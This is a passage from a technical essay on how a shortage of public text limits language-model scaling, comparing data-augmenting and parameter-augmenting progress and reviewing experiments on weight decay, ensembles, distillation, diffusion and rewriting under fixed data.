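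*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives a slightly more encouraging theoretical result for large corpora. It studies linear regression, a much simpler problem, and measures repetition by how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match several passes over the original. By this measure, larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times. Chai and Xiong found something similar when the amount of text per parameter grew, but when text and model size grew together, the best number of epochs barely changed.

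### Overfitting and parameter-augmenting progress

The overfitting penalty complicates the claim that parameter-augmenting progress cannot pass the floor. Suppose a new architecture lets a network match the performance of one twice its size. If overfitting depends on the actual number of parameters, the smaller network memorizes less, so the developer can make more passes over the same text before the loss rises, and parameter-augmenting progress makes repeated text more useful. If overfitting depends on effective parameters, the smaller network memorizes as much as the larger one, and the only gain is that training takes less compute.

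The size of this effect can be calculated from the simplest version of the penalty. With exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a best run of about 5.5 epochs, doubling effective parameters lowers the reducible loss by about 9% if actual size determines overfitting, but has no effect if effective size does. Doubling the unique text lowers it by about 19%. These percentages are derived from the formula, not measured. The 2026 experiments counted actual parameters but kept the training recipe largely fixed, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Repeating them with an older architecture could.

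### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from Epoch AI, which has revised it considerably. In 2022, its researchers predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the revised paper, puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On current trends, developers would train on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI does not appear to have replaced this estimate.

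Two findings explain most of the increase. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that developers can repeat text, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The 300 trillion tokens already include this repetition, and the amount of unique text is more like 60 to 150 trillion. Multiplying 300 trillion by another allowance for repeated epochs would count the same benefit twice. The factor of two to five comes from the older law but fits the newer measurements well.

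The date also depends on how large developers make their models. Epoch AI calculates that the stock is enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which it expected in 2028. Developers often train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the text would last until 2027, and with 100 times, only until 2025. Meta's Llama 3-70B used about ten times the compute-optimal number.

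New writing adds little to the supply of training data. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that data on the internet grows about 7% a year, while training datasets grow 200%. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* says, citing Common Crawl statistics, that web data grows roughly linearly, whereas training compute grows exponentially.

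The data term can be small even when data runs out. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, it would be about 0.04 after a single pass over 300 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 0.54 for 20 billion. The larger figure for tokens is far beyond the runs used to fit the law, and a small difference in loss may still correspond to a noticeable difference in ability. Still, the comparison suggests that the shortage matters most in fields with much less text, such as smaller languages or specialist subjects.

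### Forecasts with a single multiplier

Many forecasts combine all algorithmic progress into one number. Ho and colleagues cite Davidson's 2023 work on AI takeoff speeds as an economic model that uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. The 2025 GATE model uses it too. Both models treat effective compute as a measure of how capable AI can become, and neither appears to track the stock of text separately. Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* also groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together as gains in compute efficiency.

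A single multiplier on compute can represent algorithmic progress until text runs out. Suppose a compute-optimal run has just used all the text. Over the following years, physical compute grows 100-fold and algorithmic progress contributes another factor of 10, so the forecast is a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. The amount of text stays fixed, developers train for one epoch, and all the extra compute goes into larger models. The table gives the results with both exponents set to 0.36.

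| Case | Fall in reducible loss | Equivalent rise in compute with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier, text ignored | 71% | 1,000-fold |
| Progress all data-augmenting | 69% | 630-fold |
| Progress divided equally | 61% | 180-fold |
| Progress all parameter-augmenting | 46% | 30-fold |
| No algorithmic progress | 40% | 18-fold |

The forecast is nearly right if progress is data-augmenting, but too high by a factor of more than 30 if progress is parameter-augmenting, because the extra compute has already removed most of the error that such progress could have removed. A forecasting model could account for this by tracking effective parameters and effective data separately and limiting the supply of unique tokens. It would then need an estimate of how much progress is of each kind, which the historical data do not provide.

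The split also affects when the text runs out. One of Epoch AI's two projections derives dataset sizes from the growth of compute, assuming developers keep to the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues give a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute used to train notable models. If compute grows at that rate and the ratio stays fixed, the text needed for a compute-optimal run doubles every year. But algorithmic progress changes the ratio. If effective data also grew 3.5-fold a year, the text needed would grow by only about 7% a year, no faster than Sevilla's figure for the internet. If effective parameters grew 3.5-fold a year instead, the text needed would grow 3.8-fold a year. After four years, developers would need 1.3 times as much text in the first case and more than 200 times as much in the second.

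These numbers again combine the language paper's growth rate with larger exponents. Under that paper's own exponents and trends, the amount of text needed still doubles every year, even though nearly all progress is data-augmenting. The same estimate of algorithmic progress can therefore lead a forecaster to conclude either that the text will never run out or that it will run out on schedule.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

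The main reply to these calculations is that the supply of training data may not be fixed. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) name synthetic data, learning from fields with more data, and better data efficiency as ways for progress to continue. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not harm performance on language tasks. They estimate that doubling a dataset with code and then training for four epochs would be about as good as having eight times as much text.

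Synthetic text could go further, because a model can produce as much of it as a developer wants. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so text from a model of the same size adds about a third to the training compute, not counting rejected text. How far synthetic text can lower the data floor therefore depends mainly on how much each additional token is worth. Compute can lower the floor without limit if synthetic tokens keep a constant fraction of the value of fresh ones, but only to a new level if their value declines as they accumulate, as it does with repeated tokens.

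Whether synthetic data can ease a data shortage probably depends on the subject. A program can check a generated proof or run generated code, so a developer can discard wrong answers and add information that the original text did not contain. Nothing comparable can check a generated account of an obscure historical event. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that synthetic data had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. It still expected some way around the shortage to succeed, partly because leading laboratories were spending far less on data than on compute and could shift their spending.

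Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortage, because it requires problems with checkable answers rather than more text to imitate. The model attempts the problems, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A 2025 analysis collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Another analysis in the collection explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the training that follows pretraining.

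These gains weaken any forecast that treats a pretraining floor as a limit on AI progress, but they do not remove the floor for predicting ordinary text. Developers could also run short of reinforcement-learning problems. The scaling law has no term for the number or variety of these problems, and the estimates of effective data come from pretraining, so they do not measure how quickly algorithmic progress is reducing the number of problems needed.

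## Experiments that spend compute to save data

A developer who runs short of text but not chips can also change the training method. Since 2025, several teams have studied this case by fixing a small corpus, removing the limit on compute and looking for the lowest loss on unseen text. Their experiments measure how much distinct text a better method saves, which researchers could only infer from the historical fits.

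### Reading off a data multiplier

The measurement starts with a baseline method. A researcher trains it on several amounts of unique text, tuning it for each one, and fits the curve

L = E + A/D^α

where D is the number of unique tokens. The new method then reaches some lower loss L′ on a dataset of size D. Solving the baseline's curve for the amount of text that would give this loss yields

D′ = [A/(L′ − E)]^(1/α)

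and the data multiplier is D′/D.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) fitted such curves across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Across its methods, α was 0.23 to 0.24 and E was 1.89 to 1.96. On 200 million tokens, the baseline reached a loss of 3.75, and the paper estimates that its best method could reach 3.17. With α = 0.235 and E = 1.9, the reducible loss falls from 1.85 to 1.27, a factor of 1.46. This gives a multiplier of 1.46^(1/0.235), or about 5, close to the paper's figure of 5.17. Because α is small, small differences in loss, including errors in the estimate, change the multiplier a lot. If the best method could reach only 3.27, the multiplier would be 3.6.

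This multiplier allows each method as large a model and as much compute as helps, whereas effective data in the two statistical estimates holds both fixed. It therefore compares the lowest losses that two methods can get from the same text, much like the data floors in the previous section.

### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

As a baseline, Kim and colleagues used standard practice and tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and model size. More compute soon stopped helping. The loss rose after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

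Stronger weight decay removed this limit on model size. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which discourages memorizing. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models needed 3.2. With stronger decay, the loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters. That is seven parameters per unique token, 140 times the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 as model size approaches infinity.

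Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of 300-million-parameter models on the same text, with different starting values and data orders, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of any size. Models in a large ensemble worked best when trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a model used alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that models that overfit a little may learn different features of the text.

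| Method on 200 million tokens | Basis | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | Trained, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 |
| One model, strong weight decay | Extrapolated to infinite size | 2.29 |
| Ensemble | Trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 |
| Ensemble | Extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size | 5.17 |

The last figure rests on two successive extrapolations. Kim and colleagues first fitted loss against the number of ensemble members for each of four model sizes and took the limit of each curve. They then fitted those four limits against model size and took the limit again. No ensemble in these fits had more than five members. For a single model, the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 across three repeats, which would change its multiplier by about 6%, but the double limit could have a larger error. The 3.75-fold saving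 is better evidence because it comes from an ensemble that was trained.

An ensemble takes more compute to run as well as to train. To reduce the compute needed at run time, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained directly. The new model therefore keeps most of the ensemble's saving in text but takes less compute to run. On three question-answering benchmarks that the team had not looked at while choosing its methods, the best ensemble also beat the best baseline model, by 9% on average.

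The same paper reports a much larger multiplier, 17.5, based on a weaker comparison. Kim and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematics corpus of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, and a single model trained on the whole corpus averaged 39.2%. But the single model used settings from an earlier study. Reducing the batch size alone had raised the score of the 4-billion-token run from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might have improved the full run too. Kim and colleagues left this result out of the version of their paper on OpenReview, a peer-review site.

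### The NanoGPT Slowrun

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), run by the AI research group Q Labs, is an open competition on the same question, named in contrast to "speedruns" that reward fast training. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The main track has no time limit in principle, but Q Labs initially capped runs at 64 H100 chips for a week. That cap allows about 100,000 times the compute of an ordinary single pass over the text. Three other tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a single machine with eight H100s. The next table gives the best losses listed by May 2026.

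| Track | Machine-hours used | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 3.332 |
| One hour | 1 | 3.195 |
| Two hours | 2 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited | 272 | 3.001 |

Additional compute has diminishing returns. Increasing it from 15 minutes to one hour lowers the loss by 0.137, about as much as increasing it from two hours to 272.

On the unlimited track, the record fell from 3.402 in late February to 3.001 in late April. Averaging eight models instead of one accounted for 0.138 of the drop, about a third. Changes to the architecture, such as a different activation function and links from early layers to late ones, contributed 0.079. Training each model to imitate the previous one as well as to predict the text contributed 0.040. Most later entries combined several changes, including more models, larger models and repeated passes through the same layers, so the contribution of each change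 is unknown.

On the one-hour track, the record fell from the same 3.402 to 3.195, while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. So about half of the improvement on the unlimited track was possible without much more compute. The one-hour track's improvement came from many small changes, such as averaging a model's parameters over the last part of training and reshuffling the text between epochs.

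In March, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a multiplier of 10. By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Q Labs, had lowered the loss to 2.987 and raised the multiplier to about 12.9 in *q0*. They saved a copy of the model every two epochs instead of training every member from scratch, and raised the learning rate after each copy so that the next one would settle on different parameter values. They also trained each new copy to imitate the previous one. They then used a small held-out set to set each copy's weight in the average.

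The method also saves compute compared with an ordinary ensemble. Eight independently trained models reached a loss of 3.048 after 256 epochs in total. Mandal and colleagues matched this after about 56 epochs, or 67 when they limited themselves to eight copies. Running the predecessor to get its predictions can increase the compute per epoch by up to a third, so the 4.6-fold saving in epochs may be closer to a 3.5-fold saving in compute.

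The multipliers of 12.9 and 5.17 have different baselines. For 5.17, Kim and colleagues let their baseline repeat the text as often as was useful. For 12.9, the baseline is a standard nanochat model, which Q Labs describes as a one-epoch baseline. In the runs of Mandal and colleagues, three additional epochs lowered the loss of one ordinary model from 3.802 to 3.365, more than half of the total drop to the final 2.987. Much of the larger multiplier therefore probably comes from repetition.

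Extra compute also has to go into repeating the data before it goes into averaging models. An ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each reached only 3.687, far worse than one model trained for four epochs with the same compute.

Multipliers based on benchmark scores are less reliable than those based on loss. Training for 960 epochs instead of 256 raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 65.7% to 66.0%, which Mandal and colleagues convert into a rise in the data efficiency multiplier from 14.2 to 16.0. The accuracy gain is only 0.3 percentage points, while the standard error on each benchmark is more than one point.

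### Which errors an ensemble can remove

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, offer an explanation for the success of ensembles. In their experiments on 10 to 100 million tokens, a single model did best after 9 to 14 epochs. At the same training compute, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide as each of them, with about four times as many parameters.

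Their theory covers a much simpler learning problem, a form of linear regression on random features. There, the expected loss of an ensemble of K models is

loss = C + (S − C)/K

S is the expected squared error of one model, and C is the expected product of the errors of two different models on the same input. Averaging K models tends to cancel the errors that vary between them, so the contribution of those errors shrinks as 1/K. Overfitting increases these errors late in training, but averaging reduces them, so the members of an ensemble can train for longer. Adding models does not reduce C, because they all learned from the same examples.

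In the theory, the remaining error shrinks only when the dataset grows, so an ensemble lowers the data floor but doesn't remove it. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that all three of their methods had nearly the same exponent, since a method that lowers the floor by a constant proportion has the same data multiplier at every dataset size.

### Diffusion models on repeated text

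Another approach changes what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary (autoregressive) language model predicts the next token. Each pass over a document hides different tokens, so the model trains on a different problem each time.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, varying the amount of unique text, the model size and the number of epochs. When text was scarce, the diffusion models reached lower validation losses and also did better on other tasks. The proposed explanation is that diffusion models learn to predict tokens in many different orders, while autoregressive models always predict them from left to right. Scaling laws fitted to the two groups indicate how much compute diffusion models need to outperform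 autoregressive ones on a given amount of text.

Kim and colleagues object that this and other recent studies of scarce data did not tune regularization, and that most did not train for the best number of epochs. Strong weight decay alone roughly doubled the effective data of their own autoregressive models, so part of diffusion's advantage may come from comparing it with autoregressive models that overfitted unnecessarily. A fair comparison would tune weight decay for both kinds of model and allow ensembles of both.

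Diffusion does not appear in the Slowrun's record tables, which is further evidence against a decisive advantage. This evidence is weak because few entrants may have tried diffusion, and because researchers usually report an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss instead of its exact value, which is a handicap in a contest decided by loss.

### Rewriting a fixed corpus

A developer can also have a model rewrite the corpus, then train on both versions. If the rewriting model learned from other text, however, it may add facts that the corpus never contained, and part of the gain would then come from that other text.

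Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their distillation experiments. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the 200 million tokens, used it to generate new text without any prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text. This raises the data multiplier from about 1.5 to 2.3 on the baseline's fitted curve. The process used no outside text, so transferred knowledge cannot explain the gain.

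This can work without the first model knowing more about the language than its training text contained, because ordinary training does not extract everything in that text. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a model learning from another model's output behaves like an average of the two, which would make self-distillation an implicit form of ensembling. Mixing in the original text was important. Other researchers have found that models trained on generated text can get steadily worse.

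Experiments in which a model rewrites existing documents are harder to interpret. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a test with 1.3 million tokens of articles and comprehension questions about them. The model wrote 840 million tokens of paraphrases, about 650 for each original token, and improved by 16.6% after training on them. Because the model wrote the paraphrases itself, it could not have learned from a better-informed rewriter. However, it already had the general knowledge of language needed to paraphrase, so the test shows that a trained model can get more out of a small new corpus, not that a model can learn from 1.3 million tokens alone.

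The same work found a more serious limitation, which is that Llama 1B Instruct was too weak to write useful paraphrases. In experiments that started from scratch with 200 million tokens, the researchers' own models were not capable enough, so they had to use a larger rewriter. A multiplier calculated from such a run includes the 200 million tokens but omits all the text used to train the rewriter.

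Some evidence suggests that the gain does not come mainly from the rewriter's knowledge. In the same experiments, using a stronger rewriter stopped helping beyond a certain point. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, similarly reports that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of its text, in tests on models trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion of rewritten text. If the gain came mainly from transferred knowledge, more knowledgeable rewriters should have produced better training text. This argument is incomplete, because all the rewriters compared may have passed on the same common knowledge.

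The distinction may matter little in practice to a small developer, since a model trained by another company is a legitimate source of knowledge. A leading developer that has already used the public stock of text can't turn to a model with more knowledge than its own to rewrite that text. Its own models can help only by getting more out of the same text, as in the self-distillation test. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method with this aim, in which the developer retrains the rewriting model whenever progress stalls so that it stays faithful to the source documents while focusing on what the main model has not yet learned.

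### The cost in compute

The largest savings in text require a lot of compute. The table compares three methods with the baseline run that would reach the same loss with more text. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the baseline model is as large as one ensemble member, and that the baseline trains for four epochs for Kim and colleagues and one for Q Labs.

| Method | Unique tokens | Tokens the baseline needs | Compute relative to the matching baseline |
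|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 750 million | About 5 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, 256 epochs | 100 million | 1.2 billion | At least 21 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 epochs | 100 million | 1.29 billion | At least 74 times |

The figure for Kim and colleagues assumes that each member trained for 16 epochs, following their rule of doubling the best number for a single model. The figures for Mandal and colleagues are too low because they omit the compute used for imitation and for passing the text through ten of the model's thirty layers five times. The last step, from 256 to 960 epochs, is especially inefficient because it takes 3.75 times the compute and raises the multiplier by only about 8%.

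All three methods would count as steps backward if progress were measured by the compute needed to reach a given loss with unlimited text. The ensemble of Kim and colleagues would have a compute-equivalent gain of about one-fifth. Treating its 3.75-fold gain in effective data as an equal gain in effective compute would instead make it look like a large improvement. Neither number reflects that the method uses more compute to save data. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how scarce each resource is.

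Some data savings require little or no extra compute. Weight decay itself adds almost no operations; the extra compute comes from the larger models that it makes useful. The improvements on the Slowrun's one-hour track needed little additional compute. Mandal and colleagues reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss from a fixed amount of text, so methods designed to save data can also produce compute-augmenting progress.

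### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues predict that their multiplier will persist on larger datasets, because the fitted curves for the three methods have similar exponents and irreducible losses. Their measurements cover only an eightfold range of dataset sizes, up to 1.6 billion tokens. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens, to which the prediction would have to be extrapolated, is more than 6,000 times as large.

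Small errors in the fit matter over such a long extrapolation. With an exponent of 0.235, the baseline's reducible loss would fall from 1.85 at 200 million tokens to about 0.15 at 10 trillion. A constant fivefold multiplier would then lower the loss by only about 0.05. The fitted irreducible losses differ by up to 0.07 between methods, so the fits cannot show whether any advantage would remain. Q Labs also says that how its winning methods behave at larger scale is an open question.

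Compute is a more immediate obstacle. The ensemble of five models took roughly 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP to train on 200 million tokens. If a developer keeps the same number of parameters per token and the same number of epochs, compute grows with the square of the dataset size. A budget of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Epoch AI expected for the largest runs in 2028, would then be enough for about 4 trillion unique tokens, while the public stock is roughly 60 to 150 trillion. The theory of Yang and colleagues also implies that the compute at which overfitting begins to matter grows faster than the square of the dataset size.

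A developer could use smaller models instead, but the gains depend partly on model size. Kim and colleagues estimate that even an infinite ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than one very large model. Extreme repetition and ensembling therefore seem most useful for subjects with little text, where a developer has enough compute for many parameters per token. The mathematics experiment tested such a case, though its multiplier is doubtful.

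Rewriting has already been used at larger scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a rewritten corpus of 486 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues note that developers of the strongest open models have adopted rewriting. This adoption does not show how much unique text rewriting saves, because those developers were also adding fresh text and often used rewriting models trained on other data.

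### Known methods and new ones

Most of these techniques are older than large language models. Kim and colleagues point out that weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and ensembling were common when researchers worked with small collections of text or images. These methods helped produce the best results on Penn Treebank, one of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' sample. Saving several copies of a network from one training run dates back to at least 2017, and training a new network to imitate one with the same architecture dates back to 2018.

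Developers had little reason to use the compute-intensive versions while fresh text was plentiful. A model that sees each token once has little chance to memorize it, and a developer with more compute could train a larger model on more text. Economists would call a return to known methods substitution rather than technical progress, because the producer is switching to an existing technique in response to a change in relative scarcity, not gaining a new one.

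A developer who can switch training methods as well as enlarge the model has more ways to replace text with compute. An elasticity of substitution such as 0.74, which comes from a scaling law fitted to one training recipe, may therefore understate how well developers can adapt to a shortage of text.

Some of the methods in these experiments are new. Mandal and colleagues combined older ideas into a procedure that needs far fewer epochs than an ordinary ensemble, and several entries on the Slowrun's one-hour track use recent forms of attention and a recent optimizer. But the rapid fall in the Slowrun's losses during its first months does not give an annual rate of data-augmenting progress, because entrants began with many known techniques that nobody had tuned for this problem, and they will use up the easiest gains first.

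Researchers could separate the two explanations by training designs from different years on the same small corpus, applying strong weight decay, data repetition and ensembling to each. If a 2019 design came close to the best 2026 results, the savings would come mainly from methods that were available all along. A large gap would be evidence that newer algorithms themselves need less text.
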